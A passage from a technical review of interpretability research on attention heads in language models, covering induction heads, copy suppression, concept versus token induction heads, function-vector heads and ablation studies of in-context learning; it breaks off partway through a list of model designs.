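Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using the sparse-autoencoder features that each head contributes to most, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. They judged this from examples, so the estimate doesn't measure how much each role contributes to the model's predictions. But it suggests that the neat categories of the two-layer model may not carry over to GPT-2 small.

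*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) is a good precedent for measuring how much of a GPT-2 head's behaviour one explanation covers, although the head it studied has nearly the opposite function to an induction head. It is one of the negative name movers that Variengien and his co-authors had found using sentences about Mary and John. The paper proposed that the head has the same main role in all text. If earlier layers already predict a token, and that token occurs earlier in the text, the head attends to it and makes the model less likely to predict it. This keeps the model from copying too confidently.

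A test of this proposal removed everything the head does except copy suppression and compared the model's predictions on OpenWebText with those of the intact model. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, measured by the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. This difference is never negative, so gains on some tokens could not cancel losses on others. The test was not restricted to tokens where the explanation was likely to work.

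For both reasons, 76.9% is a more impressive result than the similar-looking figures in Redwood's table. An experimenter could run the same test on an induction head in GPT-2 small by keeping only the head's attention to tokens that followed an earlier match and only the copying part of its output, then measuring how much of its effect on ordinary web pages remained. That would answer the question about ordinary text more directly than a test on selected tokens.

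### Larger models

For larger models, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) breaks down a head's attention into interactions between features. It identifies which features at the current position and at an earlier one combined to make the head attend there. One of its examples is induction, in a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". This method can show what the query and key contain in a particular case, which the path-based hypotheses in causal scrubbing leave open. But it explains one prompt at a time, and a handful of well-chosen prompts can't establish how much of a head's behavior on ordinary text follows the same pattern.

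Luick (2024) wrote in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* that nobody had yet scaled the circuit account of induction from toy models to large ones. His experiments trace induction through whole layers instead of single heads. He gave Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL repeated sequences of 64 random tokens. He shrank one token's input vector by a few percent and measured how far the change spread to other positions as it passed through the layers.

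Suppose the altered token is "seven" in "... river seven ... river seven". If the model performs induction, the change should affect the vector at the second "river", where the model predicts "seven". In Gemma's early layers, the effect was instead strongest at the second "seven". From about the fifteenth to the twentieth of its 26 layers, the strongest effect moved back one position, to the second "river". In GPT-2-XL, it made the same shift smoothly over the middle layers, while in Llama it moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling.

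The early peak means that the model first links each token with its own earlier occurrence. Heads that attend to copies of the current token, like those in Redwood's model, would produce this link, as would the first step of pointer arithmetic. Luick's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the two-head mechanism leaves out a good deal of what happens before the induction step.

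In Gemma, attention layers and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the total effect, and much of the late increase came from MLP layers. The MLP layers may only amplify a prediction that the heads have already made, so this result doesn't show that they do half the matching. The size of a change in the residual stream is also not the same as its effect on the loss. Even so, Redwood's percentages may not apply to models like Gemma, because they come from a model without MLP layers, which can't have this kind of amplification. Luick used only repeated random tokens, and he expects ordinary text to involve more complex relations between tokens than the pairs he measured.

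## Are the heads that copy random tokens also the ones that translate?

Olsson and colleagues found some heads that do both. In a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, they looked for heads that pass the random-token test and also do something less literal with other text. They published three examples:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
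| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

As expected, the first head repeats names and whole sentences that occurred earlier. The argument for fuzzy copying depends on the other two heads.

Olsson and colleagues examined the translation head on text in English, French and German. As the model processes a sentence it has already seen in another language, the head attends to the earlier word that corresponds to the next word. Its attention jumps around the earlier sentence because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens a word takes. On the whole the head helps predict the translation, but it does not always raise the translation's logit, even when it attends to the right word. The researchers guess that later layers have to process its output further.

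That guess could also explain the low copying score. The score runs from −1 to 1 and measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it would miss anything that later layers convert into a word. Still, the behavioural definition of an induction head requires both prefix matching and copying, and with a score of 0.20 this head only weakly meets the copying requirement.

The pattern-matching head works on invented text in which each line follows one of four templates and ends with a number for that template. "January bird" and "April fish" both consist of a month and an animal, while "grey bird" follows a different template. To predict the number after "January bird", the model has to find an earlier line that follows the same template. The head attends mainly to "April fish" and much less to "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with the current line. On a range of similar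 problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions. With four equally common templates, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% on the correct ones.

The paper places this head in layer 8 in its table but in layer 26 in its text. The difference matters somewhat because a head in layer 26 can use the output of 18 more layers.

Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as showing plausibility only. It consists of a few examples chosen by hand, and they did not remove the heads to see whether translation got worse. They suggest two reasons why one head might do both jobs:

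- The head may run a general procedure for completing patterns by similarity, with exact copying as the special case where the similarity is perfect. Copying English is then like translating from English into English.
- The head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers. Those layers may give an English word and its French translation nearly the same representation.

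If either explanation holds for most of the heads involved, removing the heads that copy random tokens best should also damage translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four open models and found that in most cases removing these heads did not damage translation.

### When a word and its translation differ in length

The paper starts from a problem with translating one token at a time. In one example, the French for "potatoes" is four tokens, beginning with "p" and "ommes", while the English is two, "pot" and "atoes".

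Suppose a prompt lists French words and then their English translations, and the model is about to write "potatoes". A head that works token by token would attend to "p", the first token of the French word. But many French words start with "p", so that token gives almost no information about the English word. If the model writes "pot" anyway, the head next needs a French token that corresponds to "atoes", but the next one is "ommes", which doesn't correspond to any part of the English word.

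Feucht and colleagues proposed that models solve this problem with a second kind of head, the concept induction head, which copies the meaning of a whole word at once. They call heads that copy the next token verbatim "token induction heads". Earlier research had found that models tend to gather a word's meaning at its last token. The bird name "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and only the vector at "wing" can represent the bird, because the model has not read the full name before then.

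The idea of two routes comes from the psychology of reading. People can read a familiar word as a unit or sound it out letter by letter. Patients with deep dyslexia have lost the second route and sometimes replace a word with one related in meaning. One patient read CANARY aloud as "parrot".

### Two causal scores

The researchers used activation patching to find the two kinds of head. The donor prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", a line break, the same random tokens again, and finally "w". The receiver prompt had the same second half but different random tokens in the first half, so it contained nothing to copy. The researchers took one head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same position in the receiver. They then checked whether this made the model more likely to predict "ax" after "w".

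They looked at "ax" because any head that copies could supply "w", the next token. The inserted output stays in the vector at its position, where heads in later layers can read it when the model reaches "w". It would then help the model predict "ax" too if it represented the whole of "waxwing", but should not if it represented only "w".

The concept copying score of a head h is the average effect over a set C of 1,024 names and other entities, where c₂ is the second token of each:

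$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{receiver with } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{receiver})\right]$$

For the token copying score, random strings R replace the entities, and the researchers measure the effect on the first token, r₁:

$$\text{token copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[P(r_1 \mid \text{receiver with } h \text{ patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{receiver})\right]$$

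A head could get a high concept score by copying any two tokens in a row, whether or not they form a word. To check for this, the team also measured the effect on the second token of random strings. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest for real entities. Some heads may copy short lists of tokens, but this can't explain most of what the top concept heads do.

The concept scores are small in absolute terms. The top head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the next head. Such small differences would be a weak basis for a ranking if no other test supported it.

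The four models were Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They are similar in size, but Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on 2 trillion to more than 15 trillion. In all four, most heads at the top of one ranking were not at the top of the other. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Concept heads were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Token heads were more scattered, and more of them were in late layers.

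### Where each kind of head attends

The patching scores measure what a head contributes but not where it attends. To measure attention, Feucht and colleagues placed a name of two to five tokens in the first half of a repeated random sequence. Their last-token matching score is how much attention a head pays to the last token of that name from the point in the second half where the name is about to repeat. Their next-token matching score, a version of the prefix-matching score, does the same for the first token of a random string. Both scores weight attention by the size of what the head would copy from each position, so attention to an unimportant token counts for less.

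Token heads mostly attended to the next token, and concept heads to the end of the next word. In one example, Llama-2-7b had read "the windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", and had then reached "the" again. Its top token heads attended to "window", and its top concept heads to "ane".

In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated with next-token matching at 0.63, and concept copying correlated with last-token matching at 0.44. Where a head attends therefore accounts for only about 40% of the variation in token copying and 19% in concept copying. The relationships were also significant in the other models, though noisy.

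A string of random tokens contains no words, so it has no word endings for a concept head to attend to. A head could therefore be essential for translating long words and still get a low prefix-matching score on the random-token test.

### Removing one kind of head and then the other

For the ablations, the team gave the models a numbered list of ten words, then a second list with their translations, and the model had to complete the tenth item. If the French word was "flocon", for example, the correct English answer was "flake". In other versions, the second list contained synonyms, antonyms or the same words in capitals. In two more, it was an exact copy of the first list, which contained either English words or strings of random tokens. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct, and left out pairs whose first tokens were the same.

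They replaced the outputs of the top heads in one ranking with averages, gradually increasing the number of heads, and then did the same with the other ranking. The results for Llama-2-7b were clear:

| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Translation | little change | drops sharply |
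| Synonyms | little change | drops sharply |
| Antonyms | little change | drops sharply |

The general damage that removing a group of heads often does can't explain this pattern, because each removal left intact the tasks that the other one damaged. English copying and capitalising words survived both removals. Copying presumably survived because a model can copy "windowpane" either token by token or by its meaning. The result for synonyms is less informative because the intact model was already poor at them.

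Concept heads can't produce antonyms on their own. To answer "messy" with "neat", a model needs the meaning of "messy" and a way to reverse it. Function-vector heads, which encode the task, are one candidate for the reversal. Removing them also damaged the tasks that depend on meaning.

These lists test only half of Olsson and colleagues' idea of fuzzy copying. The tenth answer and the tenth word in the first list both follow "10.", so a head can find the right place by an exact match, and only the copying has to be fuzzy. Running text, as in Olsson and colleagues' translation example, usually has no such markers, so the head also has to find the right place by similarity. Feucht and colleagues' scores have the same limitation, because the same random tokens come before the word both times.

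### From copying to paraphrasing

If token heads handle the exact wording and concept heads handle the meaning, a model without token heads should keep the meaning of a passage but lose some of its wording. The researchers gave Llama-2-7b a long sentence twice and let it continue. The intact model copied the sentence exactly. With the top 32 token heads removed, the model reordered the clauses, changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", and replaced "in many cases" with "many times".

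Similarly, without its top 32 token heads, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. None of the other three models produced an equivalent program, and Llama-2-7b's version was shorter but wrong.

These are individual examples, and the team chose to remove 32 heads because that number brought out paraphrasing without stopping the copying altogether. The effect also depends on the kind of text. When asked to copy a word list instead of a sentence, Llama-2-7b wrote new sentences containing some of the words, while OLMo and Pythia reproduced none of them.

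### A Spanish word comes out in Chinese

Another experiment tested whether the meanings that concept heads copy are tied to a particular language. The donor prompt was a Spanish-to-Italian translation task, and the receiver prompt was a Japanese-to-Chinese task with a different word. The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the donor prompt and inserted them at the end of the receiver prompt. When the Spanish word was "niño" (child), Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads' outputs evidently carried the word's meaning but did not determine the language of the answer.

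The effect was strongest with about 80 heads, about the same number at which the ablations had most clearly separated translation from nonsense copying. The team found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with other languages.

Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads had the opposite effect in one case. When the donor prompt translated from French into English and the receiver from German into Russian, the model kept the receiver's word but wrote it in English. Moving outputs from the Spanish–Italian prompt to the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model write in Italian. Concept patching worked least well for the languages where function-vector patching worked best. So these models do separate meaning from language, but not equally well for every combination of languages.

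In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score was also the strongest function-vector head by a large margin. Across all heads, the correlation between the two scores was positive but weak.

### More evidence about meaning and translation

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, three of the same researchers (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) later used the concept heads' weights to transform Llama-2-7b's vectors before solving word analogies by addition and subtraction, such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. Accuracy was 80% with the transformed vectors and 47% with the raw ones. The token heads' weights brought out word forms instead, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. The two kinds of head thus seem to read different information from the same vectors.

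Other studies have looked for translation heads using translation itself. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) studied whole sentences in 20 translation directions and three model families. It found that one small set of heads determines the output language and a different small set preserves the input's meaning. This resembles the division between function-vector heads and concept heads, although the two studies selected their heads differently. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B and the multilingual model Aya, most of the heads that are most important for translation are important for every language pair it tested. We would expect this if the heads copy meanings that don't depend on the language.

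Some of the heads that translation depends on probably don't copy words at all. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) groups the important heads by what they attend to. Some attend to the source text, some to cues such as a language name or a colon, and some evenly to the whole prompt. A head's importance for translation therefore doesn't show that it performs fuzzy copying.

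The distinction between concept and token heads also seems useful outside translation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses it to examine whether a model keeps using the pronoun a text has given for a person with a certain occupation. Removing a small set of heads that the study identifies as concept copiers greatly reduced accuracy.

### Where the division blurs

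The separation was weaker for single-token words. In Llama-2-7b, removing concept heads damaged the translation of single-token French words less than that of longer ones. This fits the attention explanation, because the next token is then also the end of the next word, so token heads might be able to help. But the two groups still had different effects on these words, so the distinction can't be only about word length.

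Pythia was the least clear case. Removing its token heads also made it worse at translation and at producing synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they don't have a good explanation, but suggest that the two kinds of head may not have fully separated because Pythia was trained on much less text. That is plausible, but Pythia differs from the other models in other ways too, and one model isn't enough to confirm it. In OLMo, removing the concept heads also made the model worse at copying nonsense.

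Every model also had a few heads that seemed to do both. The third-best token copier in Llama-2-7b also attended a fair amount to the ends of words, including "ane" in "windowpane". The researchers suggest that such a head may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a whole word. This is close to Olsson and colleagues' first explanation, in which exact copying is a special case of a general procedure.

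The two kinds of head may also have a common origin. In OLMo, some of the heads that became top concept heads had scored high on token copying earlier in training. A head might first learn to copy the next token, then learn to copy whole words once the model can gather their meanings. Pythia's heads showed this pattern less clearly.

### Heads that follow relations between words

Two other groups have used "induction head" for heads that do something more abstract than verbatim copying. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that attend to one word and make a related word more likely. For example, if a text has mentioned a nice pen for writing, such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the probability of "writing".

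They studied InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 heads, on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. For each pair of related words, they found later positions where a head attended to the first word at least 2.2 times as much as to any other. They then measured how much the head's output raised the probabilities of words already in the text, and calculated the second word's share of the total increase. This is similar to the copying score, except that it measures the increase for the related word instead of the attended one.

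For the relations between a verb and its subject or object, the highest shares were close to 0.3, compared with less than 0.1 for arbitrarily paired words. The researchers also tested seven relations between entities, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each. For that test they replaced every entity with a single capital letter, which avoided words with several tokens.

Ren and colleagues trained a second model themselves, and some of its heads began to respond to these relations at about the same time as it began to give correct few-shot answers. They infer that the heads play a crucial role in few-shot learning, but the timing alone isn't enough to show that, and they don't report removing the heads to test this.

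The name "semantic induction heads" is also rather loose, because the measure doesn't require the current token to have appeared before. A head can therefore qualify without matching a prefix. These heads are evidence that attention heads can use relations between words, but not much evidence about whether the heads that copy random tokens also translate.

### Heads that follow an abstract rule

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the comparison with the random-token test directly. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a rule and an unfinished third. In "lamp river lamp, seven cloud seven, door glass", the rule is that the first word returns, so the answer is "door". In problems with the other rule, the second word repeats, so the answer would be "glass". The examples share no words, so copying whatever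 followed a word last time can't give the answer. The model got 95% of these problems right.

The researchers describe three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last word of each example according to whether it repeats the first word or the second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to those marked words and predict that the same role comes next.
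3. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which word has that role in the unfinished example.

To find the symbolic induction heads, the researchers patched activations between prompts in which the same words had different roles. For example, "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" end in the same word, but the rule is to repeat the first word in one and the second in the other. If inserting a head's output from one prompt into the other switches the answer to the one the other rule would give, the head must carry information about the word's role. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero as the researchers removed the heads with the largest effects. When they started with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of the heads to get the same result.

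Across all the model's heads, this patching score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but 0.82 with a measure of how strongly a head acts as a function-vector head. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are disjoint sets, and that the symbolic ones are essentially function-vector heads. The first conclusion is a little too strong, because in a model with thousands of heads, a few could score high on both measures even if the correlation is weak. Counting the heads that rank near the top on both would be a better test.

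Transformers can also solve such problems without the second stage. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained smaller transformers from scratch on a version of the task with one example. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction heads. They kept the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the vector at the final position, and a transformation that depended on the rule moved the correct word to where the output could use it. So two models may complete the same abstract pattern even though only one uses anything like an induction head.

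### How far do the accounts conflict?

Olsson and colleagues showed that a head can match prefixes on random tokens and also attend to the right words in a translation. Feucht and colleagues showed which heads a model needs for each task. The two results are compatible, and Feucht and colleagues also found a few heads that seem to do both tasks.

The findings conflict over the broader proposal that the heads that copy random tokens generally also do fuzzy copying. If they did, removing Llama-2-7b's best token-copying heads should have made it worse at translating, but it became worse only at copying nonsense. Llama-3-8b and OLMo gave broadly similar results, so three of the four models provide evidence against the proposal. The results for symbolic induction heads are also evidence against it, at least for abstract rules in one much larger model.

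This argument has a gap, because Feucht and colleagues may not have removed heads like Olsson and colleagues' translation head. Feucht and colleagues ranked token heads by their effect on the prediction, while many other studies rank heads by attention alone. The translation head had a high prefix-matching score but a low copying score, so a head like it might have little direct effect on the next random token. It doesn't look like one of Feucht and colleagues' concept heads either, since the top concept heads in Llama-2-7b had next-token matching scores of at most about 0.20, although the two papers calculate these scores differently. An experimenter could close the gap by removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, whatever their copying scores, and testing the model on translation.

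Until someone does that, the best reading is that well-trained models use mostly different heads for exact copying and for copying meaning, with a few heads that do both. Olsson and colleagues were probably right that models translate partly by finding the corresponding place in the earlier text and copying what is there. But the random-token test is a poor way to find the heads responsible. Translation prompts, or repeated words that span several tokens, are a better place to start in a new model.

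## How much of in-context learning do induction heads account for?

In small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all in-context learning, at least by the token-loss measure, which is how much lower a model's loss is at token 500 of a text than at token 50. Olsson and colleagues removed the heads of their small models one at a time, at many points in training, and tested each altered model on 10,000 texts. From the time induction heads formed until the end of training, removing one lowered the measure, while removing most other heads raised it.

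In small models that also have MLP layers, the same experiments showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues called the results "only suggestive" evidence that the heads are its main source. They ran none of these ablations on their full-scale models. Removing every head in turn from a model 1,000 times as large would take about 10,000 times as much computation.

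"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its ablations separately from its overall case. It rates them as "strong" evidence that induction heads supply the majority of in-context learning in small attention-only models and "medium" evidence in small models with MLPs, and gives no grade for large models. The "medium" grades that large models get in its overall table therefore rest on other evidence, mainly timing in training. The survey by Barez and colleagues similarly ties the causal evidence from ablation to the attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

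### Removing the top-scoring heads in larger models

Researchers who already know which heads are induction heads can remove those together instead of removing every head in turn. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova did this in two larger models, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score on random tokens, then removed the top 1% and then the top 3% (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama). They replaced each removed head's output with its average over ordinary English sentences. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

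The experiments measured few-shot learning rather than token loss. In one task, the prompt labelled strings of four letters "Foo" if two letters repeated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. Other tasks used different letter patterns, or pairs of words such as a fruit and an animal ("Foo") or a piece of furniture and a profession ("Bar"). The labels are meaningless, so the model can learn what they stand for only from the examples. Without examples, accuracy on the two-label tasks was about 50%, which is chance.

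The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B in per cent. The prompts had ten examples, except for the four-label task, which had twenty.

| Task | Full model | 1% induction removed | 1% random removed | 3% induction removed | 3% random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
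| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |

The decrease of up to about 32% in the paper's abstract is the drop of 31.6 percentage points on the repetition task when 1% of the heads are removed. The ten examples had raised accuracy on that task by about 41 points, so removing ten heads eliminated about three quarters of that gain. Removing 3% of the heads lowered accuracy by 39.8 points, to close to chance. InternLM2-20B lost less on the letter patterns. Its accuracy on repetition fell from 88.1% to 73.4% without the top 1% of heads, and hardly any further without the top 3%. On the first four-label task, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 41.3% without the top 3%, while removing random heads instead left it at 73.1%.

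The word pairs also test fuzzy copying. In Crosbie and Shutova's two-label version, the examples never shared words with the question. To label "mango shark", the model has to connect it with other pairs of a fruit and an animal, then copy "Foo" exactly. The word lists that Feucht and colleagues used for translation instead required an exact match and fuzzy copying. Crosbie and Shutova found that Llama's highest-scoring induction head, at the end of "grape", attended to words that had followed other fruits. So this head, at least, matched by category as well as by exact token.

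The researchers also tried seven ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. For these, they measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. Examples helped Llama on six of the seven tasks, and on five of those six, removing the top 1% of induction heads reduced the benefit considerably more than removing random heads did. On a task about telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the benefit fell by 63.8% without the induction heads and by 11.8% without the random ones. For film reviews it fell by 113% without the induction heads, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

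In most cases, the benefit shrank because accuracy with examples fell more than accuracy without them. The comparison matters because a head could be important for reading film reviews in general, with or without examples. But the benefit, like the token-loss measure, is a difference, so it can shrink for more than one reason. On a pronoun task in InternLM2-20B, removing a random 3% of heads seemed more harmful by this measure than removing induction heads, partly because it improved accuracy without examples.

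### Blocking only the induction pattern

Removing a head removes everything it does, so these results don't show that the tasks depend on matching and copying specifically. Crosbie and Shutova therefore ran a second experiment, attention knockout, which leaves a head in place but prevents it from attending to certain tokens. At each position, they blocked attention to every token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category as the current one. For instance, at the colon before the missing label, the head could no longer attend to the labels that followed earlier colons.

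In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. Accuracy on repetition fell to 65.3% with blocking and 59.7% with removal. The gap was wider for the two-label word pairs with 3% of heads affected, where accuracy was 82.2% with blocking and 69.4% with removal. In InternLM2-20B, blocking generally did more damage than removal. With 3% of heads affected, accuracy on repetition was 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with removal.

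Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads rely mainly on the induction pattern. The experiment shows that the heads have to read from those positions. It is weaker evidence about how they find the right position, because the block at the final colon hides all the earlier labels, right and wrong. A head that chose a label by comparing whole examples, without matching any prefix, would fail in the same way. The results for InternLM2-20B may also arise because a head's attention weights always add up to one. When the usual targets are unavailable, the head attends to something else and copies that into the residual stream, which could well be worse than an average output.

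Crosbie and Shutova show that induction heads play an important part in few-shot learning, but they acknowledge that disabling one mechanism can't rule out others. They also couldn't tell whether some of the heads they removed had another function.

### How function-vector heads are found

The second role is most likely representing the task, as function-vector heads do. Todd and colleagues published a method for finding these heads in 2024, and another group reported the same kind of representation at about the same time. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used Todd's method to compare function-vector heads with induction heads.

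Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word, and the prompt contains pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short" before ending in "wet:".

1. The researcher runs the model on many prompts of this kind and records a head's average output. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average keeps little of any particular word. What it does keep is whatever the prompts have in common, including the task.
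2. The researcher then shuffles the answers, so that the prompt contains pairs such as "hot: short" and "tall: cold". The examples no longer demonstrate a task, and the model becomes less likely to answer "dry".
3. While the model processes the shuffled prompt, the researcher replaces the head's output with the average from step 1. If "dry" becomes more likely, the head's output must have told the model something about the task.

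The function-vector score of a head h is the size of this increase:

$$\text{FV score}(h) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, } h \text{ replaced by its task average}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Here y is the right answer. If the replacement raised the probability of "dry" from 0.05 to 0.15, the score for that prompt would be 0.10. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 100 ten-example prompts for each of 37 tasks. To check that the highest-scoring heads encode the task, they summed the average outputs of the top 2% and inserted the sum a third of the way up the model. In most of their models, this restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling.

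The comparison with induction heads somewhat favors function-vector heads, because the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the prefix-matching score measures attention on random tokens. If removing each kind of head shows that function-vector heads matter more for few-shot learning, that is partly because of how they were chosen. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by scoring heads on 26 tasks and testing the ablations on 19 others, but a head that is generally useful for answering few-shot prompts would do well on both sets. Their results for induction heads are therefore more informative than their comparison of the two kinds of head.

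### Which heads does few-shot learning need?

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models: seven from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama-2-7B. In each model, they classed the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the induction heads were also function-vector heads. The function-vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

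The two scores are nevertheless related. In most models, the function-vector heads had higher induction scores than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing many heads by induction score can therefore remove function-vector heads too. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 20 are classed as induction heads and about 20 as function-vector heads. Function-vector heads at those percentiles would rank roughly 50th to 100th by induction score, so removing the top 100 would remove many of them.

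At first, Yin and Steinhardt ignored this overlap. They ranked heads by either induction score or function-vector score and removed the top 1% to 20%, replacing each head's output with its average over the few-shot prompts. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random heads. The two ablations had increasingly similar effects as they removed more heads.

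Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, but left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They call this exclusion. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random ones, while removing function-vector heads was still very harmful. They infer that most of the earlier damage came from heads of both types, and that function-vector heads are the main source of few-shot learning.

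Two details strengthen the result for induction heads. Exclusion protects only the top 2% of function-vector heads, so ablating 20% of heads still removes many with fairly high function-vector scores, yet it did little harm. Yin and Steinhardt also got the same overall results when they replaced the ablated heads' outputs with zeros or with the output of another random head.

The inference about heads that do both jobs is less secure. Exclusion shows that a model can do without its other induction heads if it keeps the shared ones, but not which job makes the shared heads valuable. Yin and Steinhardt attribute their value to the function-vector job because heads that do only that job also matter. This is reasonable, but a shared head might rely on both jobs, finding the relevant example by matching a prefix and then writing out information about the task.

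Removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy in the smallest model, Pythia-70m, but the difference grew with model size. The heads' scores don't explain this trend, because induction scores were much the same across model sizes and function-vector scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. Function-vector scores were especially low in Pythia-70m and Llama-2-7B.

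### The same ablations on ordinary text

To compare their results with those of Olsson and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt also calculated the token-loss measure on 10,000 examples from the Pile, again using exclusion. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, which is the reverse of the few-shot result. The difference became smaller as the models got larger.

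They conclude that most of the apparent contradiction between their findings and earlier ones comes from using different measures. People had taken Olsson and colleagues' token-loss results as evidence about few-shot learning because both measures are called in-context learning.

Yin and Steinhardt's results for small models fit less well with the earlier work. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head changed the token-loss measure no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found clear effects in small models, including ones with MLP layers. One possible explanation is that Olsson and colleagues' small models had only a few layers, while Pythia-70m has six and the smallest GPT-2 has twelve, so other heads may have more opportunity to compensate for the removed ones. Another is that exclusion is rather crude in a model with only 48 heads, where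 2% is just one head. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads of the seven Pythia models through eight stages of training. Induction heads appeared early, at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores soon levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared, and kept improving long after their scores had stopped rising.

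Many strong function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. Later, their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction. Some of OLMo's concept induction heads also started out as token copiers.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest two explanations. The first is that induction may be a simple mechanism that helps a head learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and that the head later abandons. This would explain why induction comes first and why heads don't change in the other direction, but not why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that the heads may combine induction with something else, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention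 serves several purposes. In that case, heads with a high function-vector score and a low induction score should be less important, but removing them did serious damage.

Under the stepping-stone explanation, a model might need induction heads to develop its function-vector heads, but not need them for few-shot learning afterwards. Ablating heads in a finished model could not reveal this role. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing for it by removing induction heads during training.

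### Where in the text does the damage occur?

The token-loss measure compares only two places in a text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* repeats Yin and Steinhardt's ablations and also reports the damage at every position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The study compares three models based on the same design, with 36 layers and 3 billion parameters:

- a standard model;
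- a grown model, which began training with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers in the middle;
- a looped model, which runs the text through one block of eight layers twice and so has fewer parameters of its own.

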